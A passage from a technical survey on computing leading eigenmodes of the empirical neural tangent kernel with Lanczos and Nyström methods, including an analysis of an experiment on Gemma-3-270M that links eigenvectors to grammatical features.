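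The product Kg is more useful for finding eigenmodes before Hirsch and Pichi turn it into a matrix. Multiplying g by K scales g's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the leading modes stand out in Kg, and multiplying by K again makes them stand out more.

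## Finding the leading eigenmodes with Lanczos, without forming the kernel

Lanczos iteration can find a few leading eigenmodes without forming the kernel, using only a few dozen kernel-vector products. It uses every input, output and parameter, but doesn't compute the rest of the spectrum. *The Global Empirical NTK* comes with a software library, gentk, that represents each matrix by two functions, one that multiplies a vector by the matrix and one that multiplies by its transpose. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) also uses Lanczos, on a JᵀJ-type matrix that can be too large to store.

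Lin applied Lanczos to the eNTK of Gemma-3-270M. This appears to be the only published computation of leading eNTK eigenvectors for a pretrained language model. Lanczos is well understood, so the main uncertainty about such a run is whether it took enough steps.

### One product over a whole dataset

The product Kv = J(Jᵀv) has to cover all N inputs, which rarely fit on a GPU together. A program therefore splits them into minibatches. Let J_b be the rows of J for batch b, and v_b the matching part of v. A first pass over the data runs one VJP per batch and adds up the results:

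p = Σ_b J_bᵀv_b.

A second pass runs one JVP per batch to compute J_b p, which is batch b's part of Kv. This pass can't start until the first has finished, because p combines contributions from every input.

The program needs memory for v, p and the intermediate results of one batch. If a JVP and a VJP each take about three times as long as a forward pass, one kernel-vector product takes about as long as six forward passes over the data. Lin's experiment uses 1,024 passages of 64 tokens, or 65,536 tokens in total, and Gemma's transformer blocks have 100 million parameters. One product therefore takes roughly 8 × 10¹³ operations, or several seconds on a recent GPU.

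### The Lanczos steps

Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a random vector by K until the result is close to the leading eigenvector, keeping only the latest vector. Lanczos keeps all the vectors and finds the best approximate eigenvectors among their linear combinations.

It starts with a random vector q₁ of length 1. Step j then goes as follows:

1. Compute w = Kq_j with one kernel-vector product.
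2. Record α_j = q_jᵀw, and subtract α_j q_j from w.
3. From the second step on, also subtract β_(j−1) q_(j−1).
4. Record the remaining length β_j = ‖w‖, and set q_(j+1) = w/β_j.

To get each new vector, Lanczos subtracts from Kq_j only its components along q_j and q_(j−1). The result is still perpendicular to all earlier vectors because K is symmetric. The inner product of Kq_j with an earlier vector q_i equals that of q_j with Kq_i, and Kq_i is a combination of q₁ to q_(i+1). If i + 1 < j, q_j is perpendicular to all of these, so the inner product is zero and no subtraction is needed.

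After m steps, the Lanczos vectors form the columns of a matrix Q. The m by m matrix T = QᵀKQ has the α values on its diagonal, the β values just above and below the diagonal, and zeros everywhere else. A standard routine finds the eigenpairs of T almost instantly. If Ts = θs, then θ approximates an eigenvalue of K and y = Qs approximates the corresponding eigenvector.

Suppose a kernel has eigenvalues 100, 10 and 1, and the starting vector has equal parts of all three eigenvectors. After two kernel-vector products, the Lanczos matrix T has 37 and 67.65 on the diagonal and 44.70 off the diagonal. Its larger eigenvalue, 99.58, estimates the kernel's largest eigenvalue, 100. Power iteration gives 99.10 from the same two products.

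### Checking an eigenpair by its residual

The residual ‖Ky − θy‖ measures how far y is from being an exact eigenvector. Lanczos provides it almost for free. Lehoucq and Sorensen, in *Implicitly Restarted Lanczos Method*, start from the relation

KQ = QT + β_m q_(m+1)eᵀ,

where e is a vector with a 1 in its last entry and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying both sides by s shows that the residual is β_m times the size of the last entry of s. As the eigenvalue guide on Netlib (2000), an archive of numerical software, points out, a program can monitor this number without any further products and stop when it is small enough.

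In the example, the residual after two steps is 6.3, so K must have an eigenvalue within 6.3 of 99.58, whatever the rest of the spectrum looks like. Dividing the squared residual by the spectral gap, here the distance from 99.58 to the next eigenvalue at 10, gives a sharper bound of 0.44. The actual error is 0.42.

The sine of the angle between y and the true eigenvector is at most the residual divided by the gap, or 0.070. The actual value is 0.068. If the second eigenvalue were 95 instead of 10, a residual of 6.3 would exceed the gap, so the bound would be above 1 and would not limit the angle.

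A small residual also doesn't prove the mode is a leading one. Lanczos can miss a mode if the starting vector has almost no component along it, but this is unlikely for a random start. Repeated eigenvalues are a more likely cause of missed modes. In exact arithmetic, Lanczos with one starting vector finds only one eigenvector for each distinct eigenvalue. A very wide network at initialisation has O nearly equal copies of every eigenvalue, so a short run on its full kernel would return one mixture of outputs for each pattern over the inputs.

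### Spectral gaps and the number of steps

The number of steps depends mainly on how far apart the eigenvalues are. The table uses standard worst-case bounds to estimate how many matrix-vector products bring the angle between the estimate and the first eigenvector down to about 0.001 radians. It assumes that the second eigenvalue is a given percentage below the first, and that the others lie anywhere between the second and zero. The starting vector is random and has 655,360 dimensions, the size of the reduced problem for Gemma derived below, so its component along the first eigenvector is typically about 1/810 of its length.

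| Gap between the first two eigenvalues | Products, power iteration | Products, Lanczos |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 130 | about 23 |
| 1% | about 1,350 | about 72 |
| 0.1% | about 13,600 | about 227 |

Making the eigenvalue gap 100 times smaller multiplies the number of steps by about 100 for power iteration, but only by about 10 for Lanczos. Lanczos should need fewer steps than this scaling suggests on many kernels, since most of their eigenvalues are close to zero.

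Later modes take more steps to converge. The convergence bound for the i-th mode depends on the gap between its eigenvalue and the next, and each of the first i − 1 modes uses up one step. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, Lanczos converges to the plane spanned by their eigenvectors long before it separates the two eigenvectors. It can therefore stop earlier when a study needs only the leading eigenspace than when it needs each eigenvector.

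### Rounding errors and restarts

Rounding errors make the Lanczos vectors lose orthogonality. Once an approximate eigenvector has converged, these errors reintroduce its direction, and the algorithm may find the same mode again. Someone interpreting the modes could mistake the duplicate for a second feature. The loss of orthogonality also slows convergence for eigenvectors, according to *Stability of the Lanczos Method for Matrix Function Approximation* (2017), and can make the shortcut estimate of the residual too small, according to Netlib. A final check should therefore compute the residual Ky − θy directly, which takes one product with K per eigenvector.

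The usual fix for lost orthogonality is to subtract from each new vector its overlap with all earlier ones, instead of only the last two. Many researchers consider this unnecessary in some other uses of Lanczos. The 2017 paper reports that the plain algorithm still works well after orthogonality is lost if the goal is to apply a function of a matrix to a vector. Chen (2024), in *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions*, warns that incorrect beliefs about how the algorithm behaves under rounding have spread between fields.

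For the eNTK, there is little reason to skip reorthogonalizing the Lanczos vectors. With 50 vectors of length 655,360, reorthogonalization takes about 3 × 10⁹ operations over the whole run, less than a ten-thousandth of the operations in a single kernel-vector product.

Memory matters more when the vectors are longer. For all of Gemma's logits, one vector takes up 1.1 gigabytes and 50 take up 54. Calvetti, Reichel and Sorensen studied a version of Lanczos that stores at most k + p vectors to find k eigenpairs, where p is typically not much larger than k. When the storage is full, the method compresses the basis to its most useful directions and continues. SciPy's eigsh, the routine gentk calls for symmetric matrices, restarts this way.

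### Working with several vectors at once

Block Lanczos starts with b random vectors instead of one and multiplies K by a block of b vectors in each step. It can find up to b copies of a repeated eigenvalue. Netlib also recommends blocks whenever multiplying K by several vectors at once takes less time than multiplying it by each vector in turn.

Chen, Epperly and colleagues (2025), in *Does block size matter in randomized block Krylov low-rank approximation?*, proved that any block size from 1 to k achieves a relative error of ε with about k/√ε matrix-vector products in total, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier theory gave this rate only for block sizes near 1 or k, and up to k² products in between. The guarantee covers how well k vectors reproduce the matrix and how much of its spectrum they capture, but not whether each vector is close to an individual eigenvector.

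In a test with a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix and k = 200, smaller blocks needed fewer products, but a block size of 20 took the least time. On one laptop, multiplying the matrix by 200 vectors at once was nine times faster than multiplying it by them one at a time. The gain may be smaller for an eNTK, because that matrix was stored in memory, while a kernel-vector product already consists of large matrix multiplications that keep a GPU busy. Blocks still let the vectors share a forward pass, but each vector needs its own copy of p, which takes 1.1 gigabytes if the kernel includes all of Gemma's parameters.

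Randomised subspace iteration is simpler. It multiplies a block of slightly more than k random vectors by K, orthogonalises the results, and repeats this a few times. It then solves a small eigenproblem in the space they span, as Lanczos does with T. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) uses a routine of this type, with optional extra multiplications, to find singular vectors related to a network's Jacobian. Each multiplication shrinks an unwanted mode relative to a wanted one by the ratio of their eigenvalues. Because the method keeps only the latest block, it usually needs more products than block Lanczos for the same accuracy. But it doesn't depend on a recurrence between steps, so rounding errors are less likely to build up.

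*Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks* (2026) compared a randomised singular value decomposition, block subspace iteration and an exact decomposition on the Jacobian of the same trained network. The paper used the leading parameter directions to improve the network's predictions, and all three methods gave almost the same accuracy at every number of directions tested. It favours the randomised method because subspace iteration must do its multiplications in sequence. This is encouraging for uses that need only the leading eigenspace, but the methods could reach the same accuracy with different individual eigenvectors.

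### Obstacles in ordinary model code

Training only requires backpropagation, so much of the software for large models lacks forward-mode derivatives. For example, fused attention kernels, which are GPU programs that compute attention without storing the table of attention weights, often have a hand-written backward pass but no forward-mode rule. Switching to plain attention solves the problem. It uses more memory, but the increase is negligible for passages of 64 tokens.

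Two other workarounds compute Jp without forward mode. The first uses the fact that Jᵀv is linear in v, so backpropagating through pᵀ(Jᵀv) with respect to v gives Jp. This requires the software to differentiate its own backward pass, which fused kernels may not support either. The second, which Hirsch and Pichi used, changes the parameters by a small multiple of p and measures how the outputs change, but the result is sensitive to rounding.

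Low precision causes a less visible error. Language models often run in bfloat16, which rounds each number by up to 0.4%. The computed JVP and VJP then no longer correspond to exactly the same J, so their product isn't exactly symmetric, and Lanczos relies on symmetry. Errors in Kv also scale with the largest eigenvalue, so they can hide modes whose eigenvalues are hundreds of times smaller. A simple test is to draw random v and p and compare vᵀ(Jp) with (Jᵀv)ᵀp, which should be equal.

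*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) took such precautions when it used up to 10 power iterations to find the largest singular value of a different Jacobian, one that describes how a recurrent model's state depends on its previous state. It ran the calculation in 32-bit precision and switched off TF32, a GPU setting that rounds the inputs of matrix multiplications to about three digits. As a check, it multiplied the left singular vector by Jᵀ, and the length of the result matched the singular value to within 1.3%. The original code blocked gradients at certain points, so the paper removed these barriers and verified that the model still computed the same states.

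Dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training, must be off. Otherwise each matrix-vector product uses a different kernel, so the Lanczos vectors don't come from a single matrix.

### From vocabulary size to residual width

For a language model, Lin removes the vocabulary from the problem without any approximation. Let r be the vector from which the last layer computes the logits, and let U be the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token, so that f = Ur. If the parameters of interest all come before the last layer, U is constant. Each block of the kernel is then U times the corresponding block for r times Uᵀ. For the whole dataset,

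K = (I ⊗ U) K_r (I ⊗ Uᵀ),

where K_r is the kernel of the components of r and I ⊗ U means applying U to each input separately. With 640 components and 1,024 inputs, K_r has 655,360 rows, so at most 655,360 of the 268 million eigenvalues of K are nonzero.

However, U stretches some directions more than others, so the eigenvectors of K_r are not the ones we want. Suppose r has two components, K_r for a single input is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and U triples the second component and leaves the first unchanged. K then has eigenvalues 2 and 9, so the leading mode of K_r is only the second mode of K.

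To correct for this, compute the 640 by 640 matrix UᵀU once and factor it as RᵀR, with R also 640 by 640. Then define

K̃ = (I ⊗ R) K_r (I ⊗ Rᵀ).

If K̃z = λz and R is invertible, w = (I ⊗ UR⁻¹)z is an eigenvector of K with the same eigenvalue:

Kw = (I ⊗ U) K_r (I ⊗ UᵀUR⁻¹) z = (I ⊗ U) K_r (I ⊗ Rᵀ) z = (I ⊗ UR⁻¹) K̃z = λw.

The columns of UR⁻¹ are perpendicular and have length 1, so the conversion preserves lengths and leaves the pattern over the inputs unchanged. Users who only want to sort inputs don't need to convert back to the vocabulary.

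K̃ would still take up 1.7 terabytes, so Lanczos remains necessary. To multiply K̃ by a vector, a program applies Rᵀ to each input's 640 components, runs a VJP and a JVP through the network up to r, and applies R. Each Lanczos vector shrinks from 1.1 gigabytes to 2.6 megabytes, so 50 of them take up 131 megabytes.

The reduction doesn't cover the unembedding weights. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) splits a language model's kernel into two terms. The first is the term above. The second comes from U's weights and equals r·r′ times the identity matrix over the vocabulary. If U is separate from the embedding, a similar reduction works. Within the 640 output directions that U can produce, the program adds r·r′ times a 640 by 640 identity matrix to each block of K̃. In the other 261,504 directions, only the second term is present, so each eigenvalue of the N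 by N matrix of inner products r·r′ appears 261,504 times.

If a model shares U with its embedding, as Gemma-3-270M does, cross terms between the two uses of the matrix break this separation. Lin avoids the issue by computing the kernel for one weight matrix at a time.

### Lin's experiment on Gemma-3-270M

Lin tested whether the leading eigenvectors correspond to grammar, using inputs from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For each of eight parts of speech, such as nouns, verbs and punctuation, Lin took 128 windows of 64 tokens, for a total of 1,024 windows. Lin kept a window only if Stanza, a language-processing tool, tagged both the next word in the story and the word Gemma predicted as the required part of speech.

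Stanza also labelled finer properties of the predicted word, such as past tense. Lin kept a property if it applied to at least 30 windows and 12 different words, and wasn't nearly the same as another label. This left six properties, which brought the total to 14 features.

Gemma has 18 transformer blocks, each with a small feedforward network (MLP) whose output matrix writes directly into the vector that passes from block to block. For each of these 18 matrices, Lin used Lanczos to approximate the top 25 eigenvectors of K̃. This took 50 steps, twice the number of eigenvectors.

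Each eigenvector has 1,024 × 640 entries. Lin arranged them in a matrix, found its largest singular component, and used that component's values over the inputs as the windows' scores. Lin then used half the windows to choose the eigenvector and sign that best detected each feature, and tested that choice on the other half.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random window with the feature scores higher than a random window without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, Lin ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, on each layer's activations and applied the same selection procedure to the top 25 directions. Lin chose PCA because about 65,000 tokens would probably be too few to train a sparse autoencoder, a more common tool for finding features.

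| Feature of the predicted word | Best eigenvector | Best PCA direction | Layer of the eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb | 0.838 | 0.789 | 15 |
| Conjunction | 0.850 | 0.797 | 13 |
| Determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 | 16 |
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 | 15 |
| Pronoun | 0.803 | 0.752 | 13 |
| Proper noun | 0.943 | 0.922 | 12 |
| Punctuation | 0.889 | 0.864 | 13 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 | 15 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 | 14 |
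| Singular | 0.806 | 0.732 | 16 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 | 15 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 | 16 |
| Finite verb | 0.988 | 0.980 | 14 |
| Infinitive | 0.9995 | 0.983 | 16 |

The eigenvectors did better on 13 of the 14 features, by an average of 0.034 over all 14. A single comparison is weak evidence because half of the data contains only about 64 examples of each part of speech, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 at an AUROC of 0.8. The error of the difference may be smaller because both methods were tested on the same windows.

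The pattern across datasets is more convincing. When Lin repeated the experiment with three new random selections of windows, the eigenvectors did better on 14 of 14 features, then 11 of 14, then 11 of 13 (one feature had become too rare). Including the original experiment, they did better in 49 of 55 comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.8901 against 0.8899 for punctuation. The best eigenvectors came from layer 11 or later in every selection.

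Lin also lists the 20 highest-scoring windows for each of three eigenvectors. For one from layer 16, these are windows where an infinitive comes next, as in "Lily started to". Fifteen of the 20 end in "to", so the eigenvector may partly track that word. The grammar labels can't distinguish this from a more abstract representation of infinitives, because "to" and infinitives nearly always occur together in such simple stories.

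Lin acknowledges that the model and dataset are small and that children's stories are unusually simple. The evidence is also correlational, as in Lin's other experiments. A high AUROC shows that an eigenvector sorts windows by a grammatical feature, but it doesn't show that the model uses that feature.

### Whether 50 steps are enough

Lin describes the computed eigenvectors as approximate. The robustness checks for Gemma vary the dataset but don't include residuals or a longer Lanczos run, so they don't establish how well each eigenvector has converged.

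By the same worst-case bounds as before, 50 steps bring the first eigenvector to within 0.001 radians of its true direction if the second eigenvalue is at least 2% smaller than the first. Only about half the steps are left for the 25th eigenvector, so it needs a gap of at least 8%. If the ith eigenvalue were proportional to 1/i, the gap between the 25th and 26th would be only 4%. The first few eigenvectors are therefore probably accurate, while some of the later ones are probably mixtures of neighbouring modes.

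This matters for the claim that these vectors are the leading eigenmodes, and for comparing their order or eigenvalues between layers. It doesn't undermine the AUROC scores, since a mixture that detects nouns on unseen windows still detects nouns. A user could check convergence by reading the residuals off T, or by computing them directly with 25 more products per layer, half as many as the original run used. The whole experiment takes about 900 products, or roughly an hour on a GPU that sustains 2 × 10¹³ operations per second, so doubling the number of steps would also be feasible.

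### Other eigenmode computations on trained networks

Other recent work has either used larger models without computing eigenvectors or computed eigenvectors for smaller models. On Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, *The Global Empirical NTK* tested a formula that splits the kernel into simpler factors. Multiplying by the factors agreed with direct differentiation to within a relative error of 10⁻⁴, but the test computed no eigenmodes. For recurrent networks of up to about 2.5 billion parameters, the paper measured only the effective number of modes.

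The gentk experiments computed leading modes for small recurrent and attention models. To obtain patterns over inputs and time steps, gentk averages the kernel over the model's n hidden units, much as the trace kernel averages over outputs. It never forms the averaged matrix, but multiplying a vector by that matrix takes n ordinary kernel-vector products, one per unit. For an attention block with one-dimensional random inputs, the averaged kernel had only one substantial mode, which was almost constant over time. With 100-dimensional inputs, it had many modes of more similar size.

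Nikolaou and colleagues computed their exact decomposition with 40 vocabulary entries and about 6,000 times fewer tokens than in their main experiments. They call a full decomposition at the original scale computationally infeasible. Lanczos would not have solved their problem, because they wanted to know how much of the learning happens in the tail of small eigenvalues. Finding thousands of closely spaced modes would take at least one kernel-vector product per mode, and the program would have to store and reorthogonalise all the vectors.

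## Using fewer data points through subsampling, Nyström and distillation

Lanczos and the exact methods run every input through the network. In *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of the kernel for ResNet50, an image classifier, on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet. Even with one scalar per photograph, the kernel has 1.69 × 10¹² entries and takes at least 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations to compute. They argue that most of this work is redundant, because similar photographs have similar gradients and therefore nearly identical rows in the kernel. If so, a few hundred inputs could stand in for the whole dataset. The number of entries grows with the square of the number of inputs, so using 20 times fewer inputs makes the kernel 400 times smaller. However, the smaller set may miss patterns that appear in only a few inputs.

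### Plain subsampling

Most studies use only a subset of their data, usually chosen at random. Mohamadi and colleagues compared kernels on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and Lin used 1,024 passages of text. Whether such a subset is large enough depends on how the kernel's eigenmodes change as the number of inputs grows.

Suppose the inputs are independent draws from some distribution, and let u be an eigenvector of the N by N Gram matrix with eigenvalue λ. Rescale it to ψ(xᵢ) = √N uᵢ, so that ψ² averages 1 over the inputs whatever N is. The eigenvector equation becomes

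(1/N) Σ_j k(xᵢ, x_j) ψ(x_j) = (λ/N) ψ(xᵢ),

where k(x, x′) is the kernel's entry for inputs x and x′. The left side is an average over the sample, and it approaches the average over the whole distribution as N grows. The eigenvalue λ keeps growing in proportion to N, but λ/N settles, and so does ψ as a function of the input. Eigenvalues from subsets of different sizes are therefore comparable only after dividing by the number of inputs. For a loss averaged over the inputs, λ/N is also the number that determines how fast the network learns the pattern.

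The accuracy of λ/N depends on how many inputs carry the mode. To first order, the estimate from m random inputs is the true value times the average of ψ² over those inputs. Its relative variance is (E[ψ⁴] − 1)/m, where E[ψ⁴] is the average of ψ⁴ over the distribution. If ψ is spread over all inputs like a normal variable, the relative standard deviation is √(2/m), as for random projection to m dimensions. If ψ is constant on a fraction p of the inputs and zero on the rest, it is √((1 − p)/(pm)). For 1,000 random inputs, this gives:

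| Share of inputs that carry the mode | Typical error in its eigenvalue | Chance that the subset contains none of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | none |
| 10% | 9% | none |
| 1% | 31% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 37% |

Random projection does not have this weakness, because it affects two modes with the same eigenvalue equally, even if one involves every input and the other only ten. The errors in the eigenvectors also depend on the spectral gaps.

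A rare mode can still be among the leading ones. Ten inputs whose gradients all point the same way and are ten times as long as the others' contribute as much as 1,000 ordinary inputs. In a dataset of 10,000, they could produce one of the largest eigenvalues, but a random subset of 500 would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

### The Nyström approximation

Subsampling alone gives no kernel values for the inputs left out. The Nyström approximation estimates these values from the kernel between every input and a chosen few, called landmarks.

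Let G hold the gradients of all N inputs in its rows and G_m those of the m landmarks. The program computes two blocks of the kernel: W = G_mG_mᵀ, which compares the landmarks with one another, and C = GG_mᵀ, which compares all inputs with the landmarks. It then replaces each gradient with the closest combination of landmark gradients. If c is an input's row of C, written as a column, the least-squares coefficients are W⁺c. Here W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse if W has one. The inner product of two such fitted gradients is cᵀW⁺WW⁺c′ = cᵀW⁺c′, so

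K ≈ CW⁺Cᵀ.

The error K − CW⁺Cᵀ is the Gram matrix of the parts of the gradients that no combination of landmark gradients can reproduce. It has no negative eigenvalues, so the Nyström method never overestimates an eigenvalue. Plain subsampling, by contrast, overestimates the largest eigenvalue on average over random subsets.

An eigenvector computed on the landmarks also extends to any new input. If Wu = λu, each entry of u satisfies uᵢ = (1/λ) Σ_j k(xᵢ, x_j) u_j, with the sum running over the landmarks. The right side is defined for inputs outside the landmarks too, so we can use it as the pattern's value there:

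u(x) = (1/λ) Σ_j k(x, x_j) u_j.

Extending an eigenvector u with eigenvalue λ to new inputs takes only one JVP per input. The vector v = G_mᵀu/√λ is a unit vector in parameter space, and u(x) is the derivative of the output along v, divided by √λ. Dividing by √λ magnifies errors when λ is small, so the extension is reliable only for modes with larger eigenvalues.

Take three inputs with the kernel

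[[2, 1, 3], [1, 2, 3], [3, 3, 7]],

and use the first two as landmarks. Then W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], whose leading eigenvector is (0.707, 0.707) with eigenvalue 3. The extension gives the third input the value (0.707·3 + 0.707·3)/3 = 1.414. Rescaled to length 1, the pattern is (0.408, 0.408, 0.816), while the exact eigenvector is (0.379, 0.379, 0.845).

The Nyström matrix reproduces every entry except the last, which becomes 6 instead of 7. Its largest eigenvalue is 9, close to the exact 9.69. Subsampling would multiply the largest eigenvalue of the landmarks' matrix by 3/2 and get 4.5. With either of the other two pairs of inputs, subsampling would give 12.6, so its average over all three pairs is 9.9, slightly too high.

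Suppose we add a fourth input whose gradient has squared length 5 and is perpendicular to the other three gradients. The kernel gains an eigenvalue of 5, its second largest, but the Nyström matrix contains only zeros for this input. The extension therefore assigns the input a value of 0 in every pattern, and we can't tell from the extended eigenvectors that a mode is missing.

### Choosing the landmarks

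The simplest choice is to draw landmarks uniformly at random. Deng, Zhou and Zhu (2022), in *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning*, adapt an earlier bound for this case. They treat each combination of input and output as a separate data point, so the full kernel has NO rows. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest eigenvalue of the error is at most

λ_(m+1) + (NO/√m) · c · (2 + log(1/δ)),

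where λ_(m+1) is the largest eigenvalue that a rank-m approximation must discard, and c is the largest diagonal entry of the kernel. No choice of landmarks can remove the first term. The second shrinks slowly, since halving it takes four times as many landmarks. For 2,000 landmarks and 95% confidence, it is at least 11% of the trace. The error can never exceed the kernel's own largest eigenvalue, so the bound tells us something only if the first mode accounts for more than 11% of the trace.

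Sampling landmarks by leverage score gives a better guarantee. The score of input i is the i-th diagonal entry of K(K + ρI)⁻¹, where ρ is a ridge as in the section on random projection. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the effective dimension d(ρ). An input with a long gradient perpendicular to all others scores close to 1, while each of 5,000 inputs with identical gradients scores at most 1/5,000. By a standard result, drawing on the order of d(ρ) log d(ρ) landmarks in proportion to their scores keeps the error below ρ in every direction, with high probability. If ρ is the sum of all eigenvalues after the k-th, divided by k, then d(ρ) is at most 2k, so about k log k landmarks preserve any mode whose eigenvalue is well above ρ, even a rare one. This value of ρ is close to the noise floor for random projection to k dimensions.

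Uniform sampling can match this guarantee, but the number of landmarks has to grow with N times the largest leverage score, so a single input with a score near 1 is enough to require almost the whole dataset. Computing leverage scores exactly takes the full kernel and time proportional to N³, so practical methods estimate them from smaller samples.

Greedy selection, also called pivoted Cholesky, chooses landmarks one at a time. For each input, it tracks how much of the gradient's squared length the current landmarks leave unexplained. At each step, it adds the input with the largest remainder as a landmark and updates the remainders. The initial squared lengths come from the gradient-norm formulas in the section on exact kernels. Each new landmark requires one column of the kernel, which takes a single gradient and one JVP pass over the data, so the program doesn't have to store all the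 gradients.

Greedy selection finds rare inputs quickly, but it can overlook common ones. Suppose 9,000 inputs share the same gradient, with squared length 1, and another 1,000 have unrelated gradients of squared length 1.1. The shared gradient produces an eigenvalue of 9,000, but greedy selection takes all 1,000 unusual inputs first. A single uniform random draw would probably have picked one of the 9,000. A compromise is to draw each landmark at random, with probability proportional to the squared length of its gradient left unexplained by the landmarks already chosen. The first landmark would then come from the group of 9,000 89% of the time.

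### What a landmark certificate covers

Mukherjee and colleagues use greedy selection in a method that explains a network's internal representation by ranking its most influential landmarks. They point out that the unexplained squared lengths add up to the exact trace of the Nyström error, so one can calculate the approximation's total error without computing the full kernel.

This certificate also bounds the error in each eigenvalue. The error matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so its largest eigenvalue is at most its trace, and each Nyström eigenvalue can be too low by at most that trace. In tests on MNIST with 512 landmarks, four ways of choosing the landmarks left between 0.51% and 0.65% of the kernel's trace unexplained. An eigenvalue equal to 10% of the kernel's trace would be accurate to within about 7% of its own size, but one equal to 0.5% might be missing altogether. If the program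 applies greedy selection to projected gradients, as Mukherjee and colleagues do in one version, the certificate bounds the error in approximating the projected kernel but doesn't include the projection error.

The unexplained trace also fell without any sharp drop as the number of landmarks m grew, roughly as m^(−0.69) on MNIST and m^(−0.74) on Adult, a dataset of census records. Halving it takes about two and a half times as many landmarks, and the curve has no natural point at which to stop adding them.

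Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the total error can be small even when the landmarks miss an entire class. If the landmarks explain every other class perfectly, the error is at most the missing class's share of the trace, which is small for a rare class. To test coverage, they ranked the landmarks by influence and counted how many of the top ones were needed to include every class. On Adult, which has two classes, the count across the three main training setups ranged from 2 to 17 for k-means++, a method that spreads landmarks out, and from 2 to 8 for greedy selection on the projected eNTK. Across datasets and methods, the unexplained trace barely predicted coverage. The count also depends on coefficients fitted after the selection, so it is only an indirect test of the landmarks.

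They provide a second certificate, for the ranking. It puts an error interval around each landmark's score and certifies the top few only if their intervals lie above all the others. The intervals account for the error from projecting gradients and merging outputs, with the landmarks held fixed. In an example with a network of 1,864 parameters, the margin required to certify the top five, allowing for variation between repeated fits, was about 76 times the actual gap. Even with a perfect kernel, the required margin would have been 28 times the gap. The certificate concerns the order of training examples for one query, so it doesn't show that any eigenvector is accurate.

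### Nyström for uncertainty estimates

Deng and colleagues applied Nyström to larger networks than most work on the eNTK has used. They wanted to estimate the uncertainty of a trained classifier's predictions. The linearised Laplace approximation does this by replacing the network with its linear approximation in the parameters and calculating how tightly the training data constrain each output. This requires inverting a matrix the size of the full eNTK. Earlier work had treated the outputs as independent and kept only a random subset of the data, an approach Deng and colleagues criticise for lacking a clear theoretical foundation.

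Their method, ELLA, works as follows:

1. Draw 2,000 random combinations of an input and an output, and compute the gradient for each.
2. Find the 20 leading eigenvectors of the resulting 2,000 by 2,000 kernel.
3. Convert each eigenvector into a direction v in parameter space, as above.
4. For every input, run 20 JVPs to get 20 numbers per output, and use these in place of the full gradients.

The matrix to invert is then only 20 by 20. The program has to store 20 vectors with one entry per parameter, which take about 22 gigabytes for a model the size of Gemma-3-270M. It recomputes the 2,000 gradients when needed instead of storing them.

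Deng and colleagues measured the error using a network with 29,034 parameters and 2,000 MNIST digits, a problem small enough that they could compute the exact kernel, which has 20,000 rows. They varied the number of landmarks from 4 to 2,000. The error fell as they added landmarks or kept more eigenvectors, and it fell faster for the kernel than for the uncertainty estimates. They concluded that 16 to 32 eigenvectors are a reasonable choice.

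They defined the kernel error as the largest eigenvalue of the difference between the kernel and its approximation, divided by the largest eigenvalue of the kernel. This is a lenient measure of how well an approximation preserves the eigenmodes. For the MNIST kernel of Jacot and colleagues, an approximation that kept only the first mode would have an error of just 2.4%.

On larger networks, ELLA could be checked only by the quality of its predictions. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, it lowered the calibration error, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy, from 0.037 to 0.007. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet the error fell from 0.037 to 0.018, and for the vision transformer ViT-B from 0.039 to 0.022. Accuracy hardly changed. These are useful gains from 2,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 billion combinations of photograph and class. However, the method also needed early stopping, which means it adds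 training data to the estimate only until the predictions on validation data begin to worsen. The gains therefore partly reflect tuning, and good calibration doesn't require accurate individual eigenmodes.

One can reuse most of ELLA to compute eigenmodes. The extended patterns aren't exactly perpendicular over the full dataset, but this is easy to correct. The 20 numbers for each input and output form a row of a matrix Φ. Multiplying Φ by the eigenvectors of the 20 by 20 matrix ΦᵀΦ and rescaling gives patterns that are perpendicular over all the data. ELLA already adds up a weighted version of ΦᵀΦ in one pass.

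The 20 JVPs take about as long as 60 forward passes over the data, while a 50-step Lanczos run takes as long as 300. Lanczos gets closer to the true modes with every step, but the initial sample limits how accurate these 20 directions can be. Nyström is more attractive when the dataset is too large to read repeatedly, or for evaluating the same patterns on new inputs.

Drawing outputs uniformly is risky for a language model, because a sample of 2,000 combinations would include fewer than 1% of the tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, and probably few of the common ones. Sampling from the 640 rotated residual components used for Lanczos would avoid this problem.

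### Synthetic data points

Landmarks can also be artificial examples made by dataset distillation, which creates a small set that can replace a large dataset in training. Mahowald and colleagues use such examples to compute a "distilled neural tangent kernel", compressing the kernel in three stages.

The first stage optimises the pixels of synthetic images until the network's internal features on them match representative averages of its features on real images. It also matches the mean and spread of the values in the batch-normalisation layers, separately for each class. The second stage computes the network's gradients on the synthetic images and reduces their dimension by random projection.

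The third stage replaces these gradients with even fewer weighted sums of them. It groups the images into clusters and computes the leading eigenvectors within each cluster and for the whole set. Each eigenvector u within a cluster provides the weights for one synthetic gradient, Σ uᵢgᵢ. The stage then adds synthetic gradients from the whole-set eigenvectors that no cluster represents well, and finally removes duplicates.

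These extra gradients are necessary because some patterns exist only between clusters. For one class of fish photographs, about 14% of the variation in the full kernel lay outside the patterns from ten separate clusters. Splitting a dataset into parts and collecting the eigenmodes of each would lose this variation.

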